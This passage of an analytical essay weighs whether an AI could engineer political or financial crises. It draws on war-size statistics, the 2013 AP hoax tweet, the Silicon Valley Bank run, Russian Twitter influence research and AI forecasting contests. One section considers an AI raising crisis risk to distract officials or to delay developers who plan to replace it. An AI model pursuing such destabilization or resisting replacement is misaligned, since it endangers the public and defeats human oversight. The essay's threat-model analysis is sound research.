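| | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, 70% each, all needed | 17% | 31% |
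| Five shocks, 20% each, one needed | 67% | 39% |

With a shared cause, the coarse plan is better only if at least four crises in five would suit him. These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge which plan would be easier in practice. They do show that five shocks help much less than they seem to if they all depend on the same weakness.

We also can't infer how often a society goes wrong from the number of ways it could. A marble in a bowl has one resting place and countless positions away from it, but it rolls back to the bottom after almost any push. A stable society may be like the marble, while one close to a tipping point is more like Granovetter's crowd, in which one person's threshold decided whether 100 people rioted. We need evidence about real shocks to know which case is more common.

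### Starting a war without choosing its size

War is a useful test because researchers have good records of how large wars become. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson counted violent conflicts between 1820 and 1945 and grouped them by approximate number of deaths. He found 188 with 1,000 deaths, 63 with 10,000, 24 with 100,000, 5 with a million, and 2, the world wars, with 10 million.

This is a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than they would be on a bell curve. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman fitted a formula to wars between states from 1820 to 1997. Cederman (2008) gives it as

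log P = 1.27 − 0.41 log s

where P is the share of wars with more than s battle deaths, and the logarithms are to base 10. This works out as:

| Battle deaths | Share of wars that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42.7% |
| 100,000 | 16.6% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 2.5% |

Wars on this curve have no typical size. Of those that pass 10,000 deaths, 39% go on to pass 100,000, and 39% of those pass a million. An instigator might want a war big enough to occupy several governments but not so big that it destroys what he hopes to control. If that means between 100,000 and a million battle deaths, only about 10% of wars would suit him.

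Cederman's *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003) tries to explain the pattern with a simulated world of states that can conquer their neighbours. When technology makes attack easier, a state may decide to invade. If it wins, it grows stronger, which changes the local balance of power and can lead to more wars. The 2001 draft, *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, compares this to a sandpile. As grains trickle onto the pile, most cause a tiny slide or none, but occasionally one sets off a huge avalanche. We can predict the overall mix of large and small slides, but usually not what a particular grain will do.

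If the world works like a sandpile, a small event is enough to start a war, but nobody can choose how big the war will be. Cederman warns, however, that finding this distribution doesn't prove that a sandpile process produced it, and later work shows that another process can produce much the same one. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how the intensity of fighting changes within a war. They found that in each additional year, the fighting has about a 10% chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly. It is about equally likely to become less deadly, except in very large civil wars, where the fighting tends to become less intense.

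A simulation that picked starting sizes, durations and yearly changes at random from the historical record closely reproduced the sizes of real civil wars. Without the yearly changes, the simulation produced too few wars of intermediate size. Duration alone is a poor guide to how many people a war will kill. One conflict in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed an estimated 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million.

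Clauset and colleagues also used their model to forecast the size of hypothetical civil wars in four large countries. Most of the forecasts for each country fell between 1,000 and a million battle deaths. The range is wide partly because the model deliberately ignores who is fighting, why and with what weapons. A forecaster who knew these things could presumably narrow it, but an instigator would have to narrow it a great deal to choose how large a war to start.

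A more general claim is that individuals can do little to change the overall pattern. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that the likelihood of a large war between states has not changed over 200 years. He concludes, in a passage quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), that people shape particular events but that the international system limits their effect on larger and longer-term patterns. The data fit this conclusion but are not a sensitive test of it. Clauset told Nautilus that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data alone could show that anything had changed (*Why our postwar long peace is fragile*). If so, someone could make large wars moderately more likely for decades without a detectable change in the statistics.

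### A false tweet and a real bank run

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value, according to KQED. Oil prices and government bond yields also fell. At 1:12 p.m. the Associated Press (2013) announced that the message was false, and the markets recovered. Newsday reported that all the major indexes ended the day higher.

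The tweet supports the claim that disorder is easy to cause, because one false sentence moved several markets without anyone needing a detailed forecast of how traders would behave. Some of the speed came from software. Tero Karppi, a media researcher quoted in Gambini's *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (2015), expected unpredictable consequences when computers act on what spreads on Twitter faster than people can respond. But the disturbance ended almost immediately, since reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. The case is also famous because the reaction was so large, whereas most false posts presumably have no effect on markets and go unreported.

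In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, as Axios reported in *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023), and the bank collapsed. Many of its depositors came from the technology start-up community, and some influential members of that community had spread alarm on Twitter. Unlike Merton's Last National Bank, Silicon Valley Bank had real weaknesses. Its investments had lost value, and most of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit.

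Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, examined how much Twitter contributed to the distress of American regional banks at that time. Banks that people had already been discussing heavily on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. Heavy discussion also predicted larger withdrawals at banks with the usual risk factors for a run. When Twitter users paid more attention to a bank, its share price tended to fall over the following hours, especially if the bank was already at risk.

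Cookson and colleagues found that greater attention on Twitter made the banks' existing risks worse, particularly when many people shared the tweets, but that a negative tone did not. If they are right, even a reassuring message might do harm by drawing attention to a weak bank. Social media would then be a powerful way to disturb banks, but whoever used it would have little control over what happened to them.

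This study was observational, so Twitter may not have caused all of the difference. Banks that people discuss a lot on Twitter may also have depositors who know each other and talk in private. Cookson and colleagues report that other characteristics of the banks and markets don't explain their results, but friendships between depositors are hard to measure.

The two cases suggest that a shock lasts when it hits something that is already weak. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, so nobody could have saved it by calling them a hoax. An instigator would therefore have trouble causing a crisis in an arbitrary place, but would have a better chance if they could identify weak institutions. Even then, the government may intervene to contain the damage. Two days after the bank failed, American regulators guaranteed all of its deposits. A few other banks failed that spring, but the country's banking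 system did not collapse. As far as anyone knows, nobody started the run on purpose, so it shows that such a crisis can happen quickly, but not that someone could cause one deliberately.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

A deliberate attempt to influence a society is closer to what an instigator would do. During the 2016 American election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on Twitter. Investigators and researchers generally believe it had a specific aim, to help Donald Trump win, and a broader one, to make Americans more divided.

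In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested for both effects. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the tweets posted or shared by the accounts these users followed, so they could check whether people who had received more of the Russian posts had changed their views more than others.

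They estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the posts. But 1% of the users in the survey accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

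Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and votes. Their best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point reduction to a 0.78-point increase. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even the top of that interval would have meant a national effect of only about 0.16 points (0.78 × 0.21), assuming the posts affected nobody else and Twitter users voted as often as other people.

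The posts were no better at achieving the broader aim. People who received more of them didn't come to see the two candidates as further apart, and their opinions on issues such as tariffs and immigration didn't shift towards Trump's. Eady and colleagues could rule out anything more than a small relationship (0.2 standard deviations) for 17 of the 18 outcomes they tested.

This counts against the idea that an outsider can easily divide a society just by reaching millions of people. But Eady and colleagues looked only at posts on Twitter, so their result doesn't cover other platforms or the hacking of political organizations. They also couldn't assign the posts at random, and they stress that their estimates may not be causal. Most users received the posts indirectly, because someone they followed had shared them, which is very different from the 14-minute conversations in which AI was more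 persuasive than champion debaters.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have done most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many people came to doubt that the 2016 election was legitimate, and this may have made some of them readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, the campaign weakened trust in elections without changing how anyone voted, a good example of coarse destabilization. But the researchers didn't measure this effect, and Americans had many other reasons to distrust each other. The Russians also couldn't have predicted who would benefit, since the first doubts were about Trump's victory and the later ones were about his defeat.

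### Crises that don't help whoever caused them

Even a successful shock may be useless to the person who caused it. The markets recovered from the false tweet within minutes. A shock can also unite the people it hits. Gallup measured President George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at 90% less than two weeks after them. Anyone who expected the attacks to turn Americans against their government would have been wrong, at least in the short run.

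Cortés and Pizarro needed factions willing to ally with them, and disorder alone doesn't create such factions. A famine or a financial crash might make people hate their government, or whoever else they blame for it. An instigator who hopes to recruit one side also has to keep his role secret, because few people would knowingly join the person who had ruined them.

The conquerors also needed a good deal of order. Pizarro was able to rule through the captured emperor for months only because people still obeyed the emperor's commands. If the civil war had destroyed the Inca government completely, capturing its ruler would have gained him very little. Cortés's allies had to be organized enough to field tens of thousands of warriors. Both men benefited from societies that were divided but still functioning, which is a much more specific condition than general disorder.

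An AI might need even more order than Pizarro's men, who could live off the land. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people must supply unless the AI has robots that can do the work. A war or a collapse of the power grid could shut down the AI along with the government it was trying to weaken.

An unsuitable crisis can therefore be worse for the instigator than none. Suppose that 10% of crises would help him, 20% would harm him and the rest would make no difference. If the five independent shocks have a 67% chance of producing a crisis, he has about a 7% chance of gaining from it and a 13% chance of ending up worse off. He can improve these odds by avoiding the most dangerous kinds of shock, but then he has to predict what each one would lead to. He also has to choose more precisely if he needs a more useful crisis.

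### An AI that doesn't mind who wins

This trade-off is much weaker for an AI with modest needs. It might only want to keep officials too busy to notice what it was doing, or to delay its developers if they were about to replace it. If it didn't want to rule through anyone, it might not care which side won a civil war or whether either side would ally with it. If six crises in ten would serve its purpose, the coarse plan from the first example would work about 40% of the time, more than twice as often as the targeted one.

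A distraction also doesn't have to last long or do much damage. The false tweet had no lasting effect on share prices, but it occupied traders, journalists and the White House press office for part of an afternoon. The bank run occupied regulators for weeks.

But a distraction helps an AI only if it has a second plan ready to carry out while people are looking away. That plan is the harder part, and it may need much more than a busy government to succeed. A distracted government still has an army, a police force and officials who follow orders, so an AI that relied on a distraction would not have met the disarray condition and would need some other reason to think it could win. A crisis might also make officials more suspicious of anything unusual, including unusual behavior by AI systems.

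An AI that could use almost any crisis also has less reason to cause one, since it could wait for one to happen. Between 1823 and 2003, a war between states began every 1.91 years on average, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

Coarse destabilization would be most useful to an AI that needed a crisis of any kind in one particular country within a few years. Suppose the country has the average risk of about 2% a year, and the AI could triple it to 6%. There would still be a 94% chance of no crisis in a given year, but the chance of a crisis within five years would rise from about 10% to about 27%. Nobody has shown that an AI could triple the risk, and the record of covert coups and the resilience of modern states are separate evidence on whether anyone could. But tripling the risk wouldn't require predicting the crisis's date, form or winner, so the limits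 on forecasting would do little to stop an AI from doing it.

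## Whether either side's claim can be tested

Nobody can responsibly let an AI try to triple a country's risk of a crisis to find out whether it could. So both sides have to argue from indirect evidence, and each can explain away any evidence that goes against it.

Someone who claims that a superintelligence would find a way to cause the crisis it needed doesn't have to say how. Showing that one plan wouldn't work doesn't refute the claim, because a smarter agent might always have a better one. If critics object that long chains of guesses fail, the claimant can reply that a smarter AI would correct its course as it went. If they object that governments would notice the corrections, the claimant can reply that the AI would wait for a crisis instead.

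Someone who claims that societies are irreducibly unpredictable can explain away contrary evidence just as easily. If an AI forecasts ten elections correctly, he can say that those ten were easy to predict. He may be right, since some elections are, but he is deciding which ones after seeing the results. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes a similar change of standard in chess. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, sceptics decided that chess took only brute force, and that a truly intelligent computer would have to master something else, such as Go or language.

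### Popper's test and judgements of risk

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard, because astronomers who measured starlight bending around the Sun in 1919 could have found a different amount of bending than the theory predicted. Popper thought Alfred Adler's psychology did not meet it. If a man pushed a child into a river to drown it, an Adlerian could say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. If another man died trying to save the child, the Adlerian could say that he also felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue.

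Popper also noticed that some claims are easier to refute than others because of their logical form. One white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens could prove it. Finding a white raven would prove the claim that one exists somewhere, but no search could rule it out. "A superintelligence would find a way" is a claim of the second kind, since it means that a workable plan exists somewhere. "Nobody can forecast politics much better than the best people do" is of the first kind, so a single much better forecaster could refute it. But it is no longer easy to refute if its defenders can decide that such a forecaster doesn't count.

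An untestable judgement of risk is harder to set aside than an untestable scientific theory, because people have to act before all the evidence is in. An engineer who thinks that a dam might burst has to decide whether to move the villagers before a flood can prove her right. Her judgement is also a probability, which one event can't contradict, so if she puts the risk at 5% and the dam holds, she may still have been right.

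She still needs some basis for the 5%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this point about P(doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity. It compares such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's calculation, but there are no records of AI takeovers to check a P(doom) figure against.

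Building up a record that could test either claim would take a long time. Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of an AI-made political crisis at 5% and another at 0.1%, that they seem equally likely to be right, and that ten years then pass without such a crisis.

Chance of ten quiet years if the first analyst is right: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Chance of ten quiet years if the second is right: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

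Chance that the first is right, given ten quiet years: 60 ÷ (60 + 99) ≈ 38%

So a quiet decade would lower the first analyst's chance of being right only from 50% to 38%. By then, AI would have changed so much that the record might no longer be relevant.

Some of the uncertainty could shrink much faster. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that better measurement can resolve from uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but their measurements were imprecise, and better ones resolved the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further measurement won't help much, because most of the uncertainty is about future events. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the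 asteroid, because research could show that the true risk is zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that it is more like nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices about how to use AI.

For manufactured crises, each side is right about part of the question. More measurement can show whether anything can forecast politics much better than the best human forecasters, but it is less able to show whether a particular plot would succeed.

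### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

Critics usually direct the charge of unfalsifiability at people who expect AI to be catastrophic. Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, is one of these critics. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay for the AI company Mechanize, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

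Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the AIs we already have. They say it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is bad but recognizably human, since Hitler was a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Her friendliness doesn't prove otherwise, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. But we trust the coworker partly because we know that very few people poison their colleagues, and we have no such experience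 with superintelligent AIs.

Defenders of the book gave several answers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count, and said that Yudkowsky had anticipated that demand years before. Others said that an AI wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. A third answer was that success in controlling weak AIs is little evidence that people could control the first AI strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues had already responded to this argument in their essay. They expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and they think people could find and fix problems during that time.

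A more general defence is that a claim can be testable against one opponent and not against another. Two people who disagree about whether a river will rise can settle it by watching the river. If they agree that it will rise but disagree about whether the dam will hold, nothing they see will settle the matter until the last hour. This defence is fair, but it applies equally to the person who says the dam will hold, and it gives neither of them a reason to be very confident.

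The Mechanize essay is about what AIs will want, not whether they could steer a society, but its demand for predictions about earlier systems is reasonable for that question too. If a superintelligence could engineer a crisis, weaker AIs should presumably be able to do some of the easier things it requires, such as forecasting political events better than people and predicting the effects of interventions. Someone who believes a superintelligence could engineer a crisis can predict roughly when AIs will gain each of these abilities, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

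### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

People who say that a superintelligence would find a way often explain why they can't say how by comparing it to a chess engine, as Yudkowsky has done. An amateur can't predict every move of a top engine, because then he would play as well as the engine, but he can confidently predict that it will beat him.

He can be confident partly because engines have already beaten people a huge number of times. Chess also suits the argument unusually well because it involves no luck, so a much better player almost never loses. Candy Land, a children's board game, is at the other extreme because it involves no skill. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves compares forecasting to Candy Land because he thinks most things we want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather.

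Most contests lie somewhere between the two. Suppose that skill decides a share s of them and a coin toss decides the rest. Then

chance that a perfect player wins = s + (1 − s)/2

In chess, s is close to 1 and a perfect player nearly always wins. In Candy Land, s is 0 and a perfect player wins half the time. If s is 0.2, a perfect player wins 60% of the time, and no amount of extra intelligence will raise that figure. An amateur can predict a chess engine's victory without knowing its moves only because he knows that s is high in chess. The chess comparison can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how high s is in politics. It is a good reason not to demand a detailed plan, but it isn't evidence that a plan exists.

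A small advantage adds up over many games. Someone who wins 60% of single games will win the majority of 101 games about 98% of the time. The chess argument therefore works fairly well for something like trading shares, where an AI can make thousands of small bets. It works less well for a takeover, where one serious failure may end the attempt.

Chess players also start with equal forces. In his Astral Codex Ten post on headroom, Alexander reports getting a confident answer from the AI model Claude Fable that no chess program could ever win without its queen, which is worth about eight pawns, though he couldn't follow the explanation. An AI opposing a government that has an army and controls the electricity supply would also start at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how large it would be.

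### A prediction made in advance

Both sides usually avoid making predictions that could prove them wrong. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, however, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They predicted, for example, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

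They think that machines dominate chess mainly because they are fast, and that speed matters much less in most other work. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a well-trained team with simple tools can come close to the highest accuracy possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed can't explain everything. It says that people were stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People could easily have mistaken their own limit for one set by nature.

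These two predictions matter more because the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test. They say in the *guide* that many readers will find the thesis almost tautological, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

The results of 2026 don't contradict the forecasting prediction. AI systems matched superforecasters in July but did not outperform them, and a bot that wins one Metaculus Cup may have been lucky. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was therefore too quick to say, before those results, that events were already falsifying the prediction. Its evidence was that AI had passed the median member of the public and was about 20% behind superforecasters. It also quoted a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, which was about a year too late.

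### What the wording leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need to be more precise. They don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and the size makes a big difference to how easily anyone could detect it. Suppose that the gap between an AI's Brier score and a human team's varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the questions are independent. For the AI's average lead to be twice its standard error, which is a common rule for telling a real lead from luck, the number of questions has to be about

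(2 × 0.10 ÷ lead)²

Detecting a lead of 0.05 takes 16 questions, a lead of 0.02 takes 100, and a lead of 0.01 takes 400. A Metaculus Cup has about fifty. Alexander's lowest estimate of the headroom was 0.02, so a single tournament could fail to detect the lead of even an AI that had gained all of that headroom. With thousands of questions, a lead could be statistically significant but too small to matter.

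"Trained" is also vague. Hatch pointed out that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams and have to answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider them. He has a point, since the prediction mentions teams. He has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest, but none has accepted.

The test also depends on which tools the people may use. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by Robert de Neufville, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If they could use the best AI forecaster, they could copy its answers, so no AI could outperform them and the prediction would be true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by specifying "simple" tools, but they don't say which tools are simple. The same problem arose in chess, where Kasparov argued until at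 least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the best computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person had stopped contributing anything by about 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the *guide* that irreducible error isn't a fixed number, because better polling and training would make forecasts more accurate. This is reasonable, but it gives them another way to explain away an AI's win. If an AI won because it had read a thousand local newspapers, they could say that people with the same information would have done as well. A fair test would have to set in advance what each side could read and how much time it had. De Neufville says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

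Testing either claim also requires deciding which events are geopolitical. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions are really dataset questions. Many forecasters had already made a similar objection in the February survey that Good Judgment quotes, saying that AI did well on data-rich questions and badly on geopolitical ones with little data. Good Judgment's complaint could look like an attempt to reclassify questions after losing, but the forecasters objected before the result, so their objection deserves more weight.

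"Against their own self-interest" is the hardest phrase to test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity wasn't good evidence, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the AI that raised donations to Save the Children in 2026, so dismissing that result would be consistent with what they had already written. To meet their standard, researchers would have to persuade people to do something that harmed them, and no ethics board would approve a test in which the harm was serious. Researchers could use small losses that didn't benefit a good cause, but critics could then say the stakes were too low.

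Cases from outside the laboratory don't test the prediction either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Their deaths are reason enough to worry about chatbots, but the prediction compares AI with trained human persuaders, and nobody can say what effect a trained persuader would have had in the same conversations.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have responded publicly to the 2026 results. In *At a glance*, they list their most important essays up to August 2026, and none is about those results. This is weak evidence, because the list is selective and ends before a bot won the Metaculus Cup.

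### Whether two years will be enough

Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting "a great test case". He disagrees with them about most things, but he wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, he would take more seriously the idea that persuasion and research have similar limits. If AI far surpasses people at forecasting, he would expect it to do so in other fields too. He thinks we will have a good idea which is happening within a year and should have a decisive answer after two.

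His own numbers support a narrower conclusion. On his scale, where professional forecasters score 35, the best AI scores about 30 and gains about 0.9 points a month. If that continued, the best AI would reach

After one year: 30 + 12 × 0.9 ≈ 41

After two years: 30 + 24 × 0.9 ≈ 52

By July 2028, it should be easy to tell an AI that had stopped at 35 from one that had kept improving and reached 52. But 52 is barely above the 50 that the Samotsvety team claims for itself, and below the lowest of Alexander's three guesses at the ceiling, 56. Two years of results could show that people aren't at the limit, but not how far above them the limit is.

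A plateau in AI forecasting would also be hard to interpret at first. De Neufville says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes make mistakes with probability. If an AI stopped improving for a year, the cause might be faults like these, which its developers could fix.

Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, but he doesn't think this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. He thinks AI will eventually be far better than people at most things, and that forecasting is an exception because so much of it is luck. A plateau in forecasting would then be no more reassuring than a superintelligence's failure to win at Candy Land, a game of pure luck. He tentatively accepts persuasion as a better test. He also limits his forecast to the next couple of years and allows that it may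 not hold for an actual superintelligence. The short time frame makes his prediction testable, but it also means that people who worry about superintelligence can accept the prediction and still be worried.

Reeves's objection matters less for the argument about manufactured crises, because political forecasting is one of the abilities in dispute. None of these contests tests causal forecasts, which is a bigger gap.

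Researchers could test an AI's predictions about society outside games like Freeciv. Governments and charities sometimes introduce a new programme in towns chosen at random, and researchers could publish the AI's estimate of the effect before anyone knew the result. Accurate estimates for school meals or job training wouldn't prove that the AI could predict a revolt, but repeated failure would be a good reason to doubt it.

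The table assumes that both sides have agreed beforehand on the questions, the human opponents and the size of lead that counts.

| Observation | "Societies are too unpredictable to steer" | "A superintelligence would find a way" |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasters stay level with the best human teams for years, although the underlying models keep improving | Stronger. People are probably close to the limit for public information, though private information might still help. | Weaker for long plans with a targeted outcome. Little change for coarse destabilization or for waiting for a crisis. |
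| AI's lead over the best teams keeps growing | Much weaker, if it rests on people being near the limit. There could still be a ceiling higher up. | Somewhat stronger. The AI can see more of what is coming, but may not know how to change it. |
| AI reliably predicts the effects of deliberate changes in real societies | Much weaker, because steering depends on this kind of knowledge. | Much stronger, especially if the changes are political and people have reason to resist them. |
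| AI beats people at forecasts a few weeks ahead but not a year ahead | Stronger for plans that need long forecasts. | Weaker for plans fixed far in advance. Somewhat stronger for feedback control, which needs only short forecasts. |
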